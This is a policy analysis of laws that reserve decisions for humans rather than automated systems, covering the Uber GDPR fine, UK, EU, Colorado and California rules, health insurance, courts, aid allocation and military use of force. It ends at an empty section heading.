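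The AP found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives examples of what raised suspicion, such as unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation or, if they persisted, a permanent one. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the violations.

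Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed any permanent deactivation in such cases, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said its policies include human reviews and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension.

A way to dispute a suspension is one of the safeguards required when an exception applies, but it does not turn a decision that software has already carried out into a human one. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. A better question for Uber's appeal is whether a short suspension significantly affects a driver. CNIL says that drivers with blocked accounts cannot take rides or earn money, which is serious for someone who lives from week to week on what the app pays.

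The fine is large even by European standards. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, compares it with the legal maximum of 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's 2025 turnover was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion and the AP imposed roughly 46% of it. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, arguing that few drivers were affected and that only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one of the five years. The AP has not published a total either, so outsiders cannot tell how many people lost income.

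Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling notes that large fines on technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Britain's looser rule and the EU's proposal

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

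Article 22B keeps a prohibition, with exceptions, for significant decisions that rely on sensitive data. For other significant decisions, an organisation no longer needs a contract, a specific law or consent, and can use almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect.

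The reform makes a considerable difference to a case like Uber's. A ride-hailing company in Britain could now let software suspend a driver over suspicious detours if it had a legitimate interest in preventing fraud and offered the safeguards. The EU rule requires the company to show that an exception covers the suspension, whereas in Britain the driver has to ask for a human to intervene, usually after already losing income.

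The change has a reasonable purpose, since some automated decisions are quick, accurate and helpful without being strictly necessary for a contract, and a company should not have to pretend otherwise. But safeguards that people must ask for protect only those who know about them and have time to use them, so how well the British rule works will depend a good deal on how clearly organisations tell people that a machine made the decision. Ministers can also change the scope of the protection by regulation, without a new act of Parliament.

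The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An employer with 300 applicants could then argue that automatic rejection is necessary, even though a recruiter could read the CVs in a few days.

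The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. In its notice on Uber, dated 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board still described the GDPR's rule as a prohibition on fully automated decisions.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 its legislature replaced that law by votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The duties in the new act fall mostly on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than on the developers that built it.

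The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if a system "materially influences" one of these decisions, which means that the system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act does not cover tools used solely to summarise or translate documents for human review.

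California's rules, part of the regulations under its consumer privacy law, set a much higher threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

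Suppose a loan officer sees a low credit score, spends twenty minutes on the applicant's bank statements and refuses the loan, partly because of the score. Colorado's act probably covers the refusal, since the score contributed to it, but California's rules don't, because the officer did her own analysis. For this reason, the technology industry association CCIA (2026) urged Colorado to narrow its test, and warned that differing state rules would fragment compliance.

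The two states also differ in which organisations and decisions they cover. California's rules apply only to businesses that exceed one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's act has no such threshold and includes nonprofits. California's list of significant decisions omits insurance and essential government services.

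**Notice.** In California, a business must notify people no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. The notice must describe how the system works, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. In Colorado, a deployer initially needs to give only a prominent public notice that it uses such a system. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language.

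A person in Colorado can have wrong data corrected after an adverse outcome. If a background check attributes someone else's conviction to an applicant, as happened to Catherine Taylor, the applicant can challenge it. The right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant cannot demand a higher rating for "communication skills". California's privacy law gives people a general right to correct data, though Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules on automated decisions do not mention it.

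**Appeal.** In Colorado, a deployer must offer people human review after an adverse outcome, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. In California, a business must let people either opt out beforehand or appeal afterwards to a human who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it doesn't have to offer either if the system only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

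Colorado's act covers many fields but also has gaps. It excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, and it covers work only if it creates or may create a relationship between employer and employee. A self-employed driver whom software suspends for suspected fraud would probably have no rights under the act. Hospitals and other health organisations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, except when they hire. The next section discusses California's SB 947, on employers' use of automated systems, with the other rules for particular fields.

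Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a deployer generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, provided the violation can be corrected and was not knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a state where thousands of employers, lenders and landlords may use such tools. People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the court then divides the fault between developer and deployer.

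### The presumption about a score someone has seen

Whether a score influenced a decision depends partly on the reviewer's thinking, and a recruiter can always claim to have ignored the score. The act therefore let the attorney general set presumptions, and in August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed two versions. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, explained that both presumed influence in some circumstances and differed mainly in how hard the presumption was to rebut. The department later chose the version that made rebuttal easier for businesses.

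The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a system's output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The presumption therefore applies if a recruiter saw the score before or while deciding, even if the decision didn't follow the score.

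To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the system's output also helps. In an example in Rule 6.3, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews the candidates and looks at their scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

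The US Chamber of Commerce had objected to an October 2026 draft that based the presumption partly on whether the output was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the system would trigger the presumption, so in Crenshaw's view the rule penalised accuracy and gave employers less reason to use human review.

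The first half of this argument is correct. Agreement between a recruiter and a program is, by itself, weak evidence that one influenced the other. Suppose each independently rejects 80% of applicants. They would still agree in 68% of cases, because both would reject 64% of applicants and both would accept 4%.

The adopted wording, as Staney quotes it, avoids this problem by relying on whether the reviewer saw the score. It is broader in one respect, since it also covers a score that the recruiter saw and rejected. However, a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence. Placing that burden on the employer is sensible, because the employer has the records and an applicant cannot know how long anyone spent on her file. An employer might still be tempted to overrule the program now and then just to have an example on record. A better response would be to have recruiters write down their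 own assessment before they see the score.

An employer that rebuts the presumption also takes its tool outside the act, so it doesn't have to give the applicant the notice or the explanation. Employers will at first decide for themselves whether they have rebutted it. An applicant who receives no notice may have had a careful human review, or the employer may have overestimated how careful its review was.

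Business groups had other complaints. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and criticised the department for not estimating the costs. The October draft also required deployers to name each source of personal data and to disclose a person's final score on request. Crenshaw said that large deployers might be unable to trace every source and that people could use disclosed scores to infer how a fraud model works. The fraud concern is plausible for a bank but much less so for an employer rating CVs. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging Colorado to strengthen its rules.

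### The xAI lawsuit and federal override

Colorado's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general may not be able to enforce it then. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that the act replaced, and that enforcement has been suspended since. Staney, writing on 3 December, reports that a court order keeps enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the adopted rules are not yet final. The act remains law in the meantime, so a deployer that ignores it takes a risk.

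The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only a court ruling or an act of Congress can override these laws.

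Congress had not passed an override of state AI laws by June 2026, when Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) described the federal bill as stuck in committee. The article's headline gives the old Colorado law's starting date. If Congress does pass an override, its effect will depend on the wording. A ban on state laws about AI could remove Colorado's act while leaving general discrimination law in place. California could argue that its rules are privacy law, which might or might not protect them.

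### One rejected applicant under four laws

Suppose Daniel and 300 other people apply to a large company for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The company's software reads his CV and gives him 41 points out of 100. It misses three years of relevant experience because he listed them under a former employer's old name. A recruiter opens the ranked list, glances at Daniel's entry for eight seconds and rejects him with everyone else below 50. The second column of the table covers the same case, except that the recruiter reads the whole CV and phones a referee as well as seeing the score.

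| Law | The recruiter glances at the score | The recruiter also makes a real assessment | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Usually allowed | Regulators, or Daniel in court |
| **UK:** Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards, unless it relies on sensitive data | Outside these articles | The regulator, or Daniel in court |
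| **Colorado:** SB 26-189 | Covered, with an explanation and a chance of human review | Presumed covered until the employer shows the assessment was real | The attorney general only |
| **California:** privacy rules | Covered, but possibly without an appeal | Not covered | State authorities |

Daniel's position is strongest in the EU. The recruiter had the authority to keep him but did not use it, so the decision was probably solely automated. The company would then have to justify its use of software. It could not easily rely on the contract exception, because a person could have read the 300 applicants' CVs. Even if the exception applied, Daniel could insist that a person look at his application again and point out the missing three years to them.

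In the UK he would have the same opportunity to correct the mistake, but the company would need only an ordinary legal ground to automate the decision. If the software had used sensitive data, for instance by lowering his score because of a gap he had explained as sick leave, the company would need his explicit consent or another narrow exception.

Colorado's presumption fits the eight-second glance almost exactly. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, a law firm's commentary on the August draft, gives a similar example of a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list. The company would have 30 days to tell Daniel what part the software played. If he asked for a human review and the company could reasonably provide one, it would have to confirm his request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. According to Staney,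 AI may not assist in that review. Daniel could correct the wrong employment data, but not the 41 points themselves. If the company refused, he could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the act.

California's rules would probably apply too, despite the recruiter's glance, because the recruiter analysed nothing besides the score. The company should have notified Daniel before processing his CV, and he could ask how the software reached its result. He might not be able to make a human reconsider, because the company need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if the software assesses only his ability to do the job and does not discriminate unlawfully. He might argue that a program that overlooks three years of experience does not work for its purpose, but one mistake would hardly prove it.

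## Which decisions do laws reserve for humans, field by field?

Some rules name a single decision, such as dismissing an employee or refusing an operation, and require a human to make it. An employer or insurer can tell more easily whether such a rule applies than whether a general law on automated decisions does. How much the human has to do depends on the wording, which varies widely between fields and states.

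### Dismissal and discipline

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

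Software may still track people's work, score them and recommend dismissals. An employer that gives the output only minor weight doesn't have to corroborate it. But even with human review, an employer may not use such a system to infer an employee's protected characteristics, such as religion or disability, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) gives an example of the practices that worried unions. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that the company's system tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

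SB 947 requires more than a power to override, but possibly not much more. The reviewer may consult personnel files, evaluations or witnesses, or just the data behind the system's output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 47 minutes while she cleared a jammed conveyor. A reviewer who called her supervisor would learn about the conveyor, but the act also appears to let the reviewer check only the scanner log, which would show the 47 minutes and might seem to corroborate the output.

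An employer that relied primarily on the system to make a decision must tell the employee this in writing when it announces the decision. The notice must state that a human corroborated the output and name a contact. On request, the employer must also describe the employee's data that the system used.

The penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage. An employer that dismissed 300 people without any check would owe $150,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek an injunction and punitive damages, which large employers have more reason to fear. Once they show that an employer used a system for such a decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the output. This resembles Colorado's presumption about scores.

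Employees cannot sue under the act, although an earlier version let them, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). Legislators also removed account deactivation from the main list of decisions and replaced "worker" with "employee". The act therefore probably does not protect app-based drivers, whom California generally treats as self-employed. Unions can waive the act in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

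SB 7, the predecessor to SB 947, would have made employers tell workers in advance which systems they used in decisions about them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". The law firm Crowell & Moring describes SB 947 as an updated version that addresses these concerns. Under this compromise, a worker may first learn about the software when she loses her job.

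The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers drivers, couriers and anyone else who works through a digital platform, including the self-employed. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Software may still allocate jobs and flag suspected fraud. The platform must give written reasons for the decision and answer a request for review within two weeks. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

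The directive explicitly covers suspensions, so a company cannot argue that one was too short to matter, as Uber might about its Dutch fine. A drawback is that the platform needs a person on duty to block a driver's account when a thief takes it over. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It generally binds companies only through those national laws, so a courier's protection depends on whether her country has passed one.

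### Refusals of health care

Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) summarises a survey of insurers in 16 states. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve these requests, but only 12% were using or exploring it to deny them.

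Patients and doctors suspect that AI plays a larger part in coverage denials. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealthcare of overriding doctors with a model that it knew had a 90% error rate. In February 2025 a federal court let the contract claims proceed without deciding whether that figure was right. Executives from UnitedHealth and Cigna have told a congressional committee that AI does not drive denials, PYMNTS reported.

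California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets one of the strictest rules. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The insurer must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible. The regulator may impose a penalty for each failure, but the section sets no amount.

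In California, insurance staff who are not clinicians could already approve a request but not refuse one as medically unnecessary, and SB 1120 extended this rule to software. The new law probably reserves only refusals for clinicians. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for them, which on its own would include approvals, but that sentence refers back to the clause on refusals.

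RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, in addition to six that already had them. The laws' wording differs in ways that matter to patients.

| State law | What AI may not do | What AI may still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California,** SB 1120 | Deny, delay or modify care | Check requests and probably approve them | In force since January 2025 |
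| **Texas,** SB 815 | Make an adverse determination | Give administrative support and detect fraud | Enacted in 2025 |
| **Nebraska,** LB 77 | Be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care | Contribute to a refusal | Enacted in 2025 |
| **Iowa,** HF 2635 | Be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request | Carry out the initial review | In force since July 2026 |
| **Georgia,** SB 444 | Be the sole basis for any coverage decision | Inform the decision | Applies from January 2027 |

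A "sole basis" rule is easier to satisfy than California's. In Nebraska, an insurer could argue that a clinician who read the system's recommendation and one page of notes had used a second basis. Georgia's rule also seems to prevent software from approving care alone. A bill in Oklahoma would require human review but not necessarily independent human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. A reviewer might therefore comply while rubber-stamping the system's recommendations.

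Insurers can also save money without refusing a claim by reclassifying it as a cheaper treatment, which is called downcoding. A ban on refusals alone would not cover this. Since July 2026, Indiana has required a health professional to review the patient's record before AI-based downcoding. Illinois will require human review of every downcoding decision from January 2028.

Private Medicare Advantage plans, which cover many older Americans, follow a federal rule instead. Since January 2024, they may use AI in coverage decisions but must consider each patient's circumstances and have a qualified professional review any refusal based on medical necessity.

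### Therapy and prescriptions

An Illinois law signed in August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. It may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and it may schedule appointments, handle bills and, with the client's consent, help with records of sessions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

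The law protects people in distress from a program that might give dangerous advice. It could also leave people with less help if they cannot afford a therapist or find a chatbot easier to talk to. Colorado's rule is milder. From January 2027, it bars insurers from covering psychotherapy delivered by AI but does not stop people from paying for it themselves.

Texas lets doctors use AI, but a law in force since September 2025 requires them to maintain human oversight of AI-generated medical decisions and tell patients that they use AI (Loring and Lee, 2025, *Mapping the Boundaries of Algorithmic Authority*).

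Utah has gone further by letting AI make some medical decisions alone. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The state granted the company a temporary exemption from its usual state rules. The trial excludes injections and medicines for pain or attention deficit disorder. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval, but it passes doubtful cases to a doctor.

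Utah also passed one of the seven insurance laws, and from January 2027 a refusal of coverage there must rest on a reviewer's independent medical judgment. The state therefore lets AI approve a prescription renewal but reserves the decision to refuse coverage for a human. This difference makes sense if a mistaken approval does less harm than a mistaken refusal, which is often true in insurance but less reliably so in medicine. Renewing tablets that were safe last year could injure a patient whose kidneys have since deteriorated, while a short delay might do no harm.

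### The AI Act's bans and its high-risk list

The EU's AI Act applies across all these fields. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
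- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material

The last ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the others have applied since February 2025. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

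Several bans are narrower than they sound. Police may use real-time biometric identification in some cases, for instance to find a missing person or stop an imminent threat. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software may still help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. This ban therefore comes close to reserving a decision for humans, whereas most of the others prohibit a practice regardless of whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

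The newest ban, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows a developer to sell an image generator that could make pictures the ban covers if the generator has reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. Anyone who deliberately uses the generator for that purpose breaks the ban, however good the safeguards.

From January 2027, California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer people's emotional states, with an exception for safety. The EU has a similar ban on emotion recognition.

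Unlike the AI systems the Act bans, those it classes as high-risk may score people, recommend outcomes and even make decisions, provided that their developers and deployers meet duties on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act's high-risk list reserves no decision for a human. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A second group of high-risk systems consists of AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

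Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because that classification depends on the product or intended use. An agent that books travel and answers email would normally not be high-risk, even if it acts with little supervision.

The duties for the eight areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law separate from the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

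Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Companies could reasonably object to following rules without knowing what compliance involved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Omnibus postponed the rules without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

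The delay also gives developers more time to qualify for an exemption. If a developer lawfully puts one copy of a high-risk system on the market before its deadline, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could start selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027 and still be selling it unchanged in 2030. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but rewards them for selling early and leaving flawed programs unchanged.

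### Court judgments

The EU's AI Act lists AI that helps judges research the facts or apply the law to them as high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. No article of the Act generally bans automated judgments. People in the EU who want a human judge must rely mainly on constitutional and procedural law, which assigns judgments to judges.

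In a December 2022 opinion, China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may not make decisions in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI may help judges find similar cases and draft documents, but judges may use its output only as a reference and remain responsible for the judgment.

Most court projects stay within such limits. India is testing one tool for legal research and has developed another that helps judges dictate orders, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Judges in California are also trying out an AI assistant, but Mihalovich and Johnson warn in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (2026) that people will not know whether it is reviewing their case. Kobie reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) that California has also barred lawyers from handing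 their core work entirely to AI.

Someone who suspects that a judge simply adopted an AI system's answer may have little recourse against the judge personally. *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (Reason, 2026) reports a US ruling that judicial immunity covered a judge accused of doing so. Immunity protects judges from claims for damages but doesn't prevent appeals against their orders, so the losing party would normally have to challenge the order instead.

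Experiments in which software proposes or makes the decision are rarer. Estonia was reportedly planning a robot judge but never introduced one, and in 2022 its justice ministry denied that it was developing one. In the United States, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The software drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final version.

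Germany has long let computers issue one type of court order, using ordinary programs rather than modern AI. When a creditor applies for a payment order, the court's computer can issue it without examining whether the debt exists. If the debtor objects within two weeks, a judge can hear the dispute. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order. This spares judges from hearing thousands of undisputed claims, but someone who is ill or afraid to open official letters may lose a case they could have won.

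### Approvals by software, refusals by people

Like the rules for Scotland's heating payment, many of the insurance rules let software approve a request but allow only a human to refuse it. Lawmakers have good reason to treat refusals differently. An insurer that wrongly approves treatment loses its own money and has the data to notice, but it has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals, and the patients affected may be too ill to appeal.

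Letting software approve requests also saves doctors time. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 800 of them plainly justified, and a doctor needs 15 minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes 250 hours. If software approves the 800, the doctor needs only 50 hours for the rest and can spend longer on each.

Laws that reserve medical decisions for humans are also easy to support politically. Arizona's legislators could promise that "a doctor, not a computer" would make medical decisions, Becker's *How states are regulating AI in health insurance coverage* reports. In California, SB 1120 had the state medical association's support and no registered opposition when it reached the Assembly, according to the California Senate. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also proposed restrictions on insurers' use of AI. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* describes states acting despite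 the federal government's hostility to state regulation.

The argument is much weaker when a mistaken approval harms somebody other than the office that issued it. If software wrongly approves a firearms licence, a neighbour may be killed while the office loses nothing. A human should therefore check approvals of firearms licences, prisoners' releases and permits for dangerous factories at least as carefully as refusals.

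In a dispute between two people, whether a decision is an approval or a refusal depends on whose request one considers. A court that approves a landlord's application for eviction refuses the tenant's wish to stay. Germany's payment orders likewise favour the creditor, and only the right to object protects the debtor. China's rule avoids this problem because it requires a judge to make the judgment, whichever side wins.

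A more common failure occurs when the budget or number of places is fixed, because approving one person uses up what another needed. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a one-sided rule for humanitarian aid, in which software ranks households and builds a queue for human review but never rejects anyone. Aid organisations have to set priorities, since official development aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025 and the UN's humanitarian plans for 2026 aim to reach 135 million of the 239 million people in need.

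Suppose 1,000 households apply and there is money for 290. An official works down the software's ranking and approves the first 290. The other 710 get nothing, although neither the software nor the official has refused them, and perhaps nobody has opened their files.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the ranking is. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of people in rural areas and missed 53% of them. With the same accuracy, the first 290 households in the example would include only 136 of the 290 poorest, and the other 154 would miss out. Human methods might not do better. Nowak reports that Togo's geographic alternatives would have missed 55% to 67%, and that a well-calibrated household survey would have missed about 37% but needed a register that Togo did not have. The ranking may therefore be the best method available, but a ban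 on automatic refusals would not protect the 154 households it misses.

Nowak's proposal lets humans do more than approve the top-ranked names. They set the weights of the criteria and can veto the software's choices or ask why a household ranks where it does. These powers are useful, but Nowak has so far trained the model only on invented data, so nobody knows how well officials would use them with real families.

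If a ranking largely determines who gets limited places or money, the law should treat that ranking as a decision, much as the EU's Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's credit score. Suppose households are ranked for aid and the money will run out somewhere between 240th and 340th place. Officials could read the files in that range before setting the cut-off, to catch mistakes near it. They would also need to read a random sample from further down, because a very poor family without a mobile phone might be ranked 900th.

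## Who may decide to use force?

Governments have accepted fewer binding limits on AI in war than in hiring or health insurance, even though a mistaken use of force can kill people within minutes and cannot be undone on appeal. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The law of war applies whatever technology an army uses. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it does not specify whether a person or a machine must do the verifying. Most of the limits that mention AI are political statements, military policies or contract terms, which their makers can usually change without a parliamentary vote.

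### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The 2024 statement is valuable mainly because it came from two rivals. But it is not a treaty, provides for no inspections and does not define control. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, did not join it.

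The following month, Congress passed section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty and does not restrict spending. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

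Both texts concern the order to launch and how people carry it out. Neither stops AI from detecting an attack, estimating its size or advising on a response, though the results may largely determine what a president orders. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right, since sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

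Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and a system detects 99% of attacks but raises one false alarm every ten years. Over 10,000 years it would report about 10 real attacks and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A president who has heard that the system catches 99% of attacks, and who has ten minutes to respond, could easily conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. The president would still satisfy both the statement and the statute by giving the order in person.

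Keeping AI out of warning might be a mistake, since a good program could learn to recognise sunlight on clouds. It would be safer to require confirmation from a second system with different sensors and to let officers see the underlying data. The Biden administration came closer to covering this stage in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. However, a later administration can replace this policy, and the review didn't specify how much the human must check.

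### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule on autonomous conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once someone has activated it.

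The directive requires realistic testing and trained operators. A weapon must stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt.

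The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each target. In 2018 the US government told other states that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the circumstances and need not involve manual control. A commander could therefore send a drone to destroy any air-defence radar in a certain valley over the next two hours, and let the drone choose the radars within those limits.

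Such flexibility makes sense for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may have less than a minute to respond, although having so little time makes mistakes hard to catch. During the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The flexibility is harder to justify for the drone in the valley, because an operator could often look through its camera before it fires, unless the enemy has jammed the link. The word "appropriate" does not settle that case. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive, though a 2023 law requires it to tell Congress of any change within 30 days.

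### The decision in Geneva

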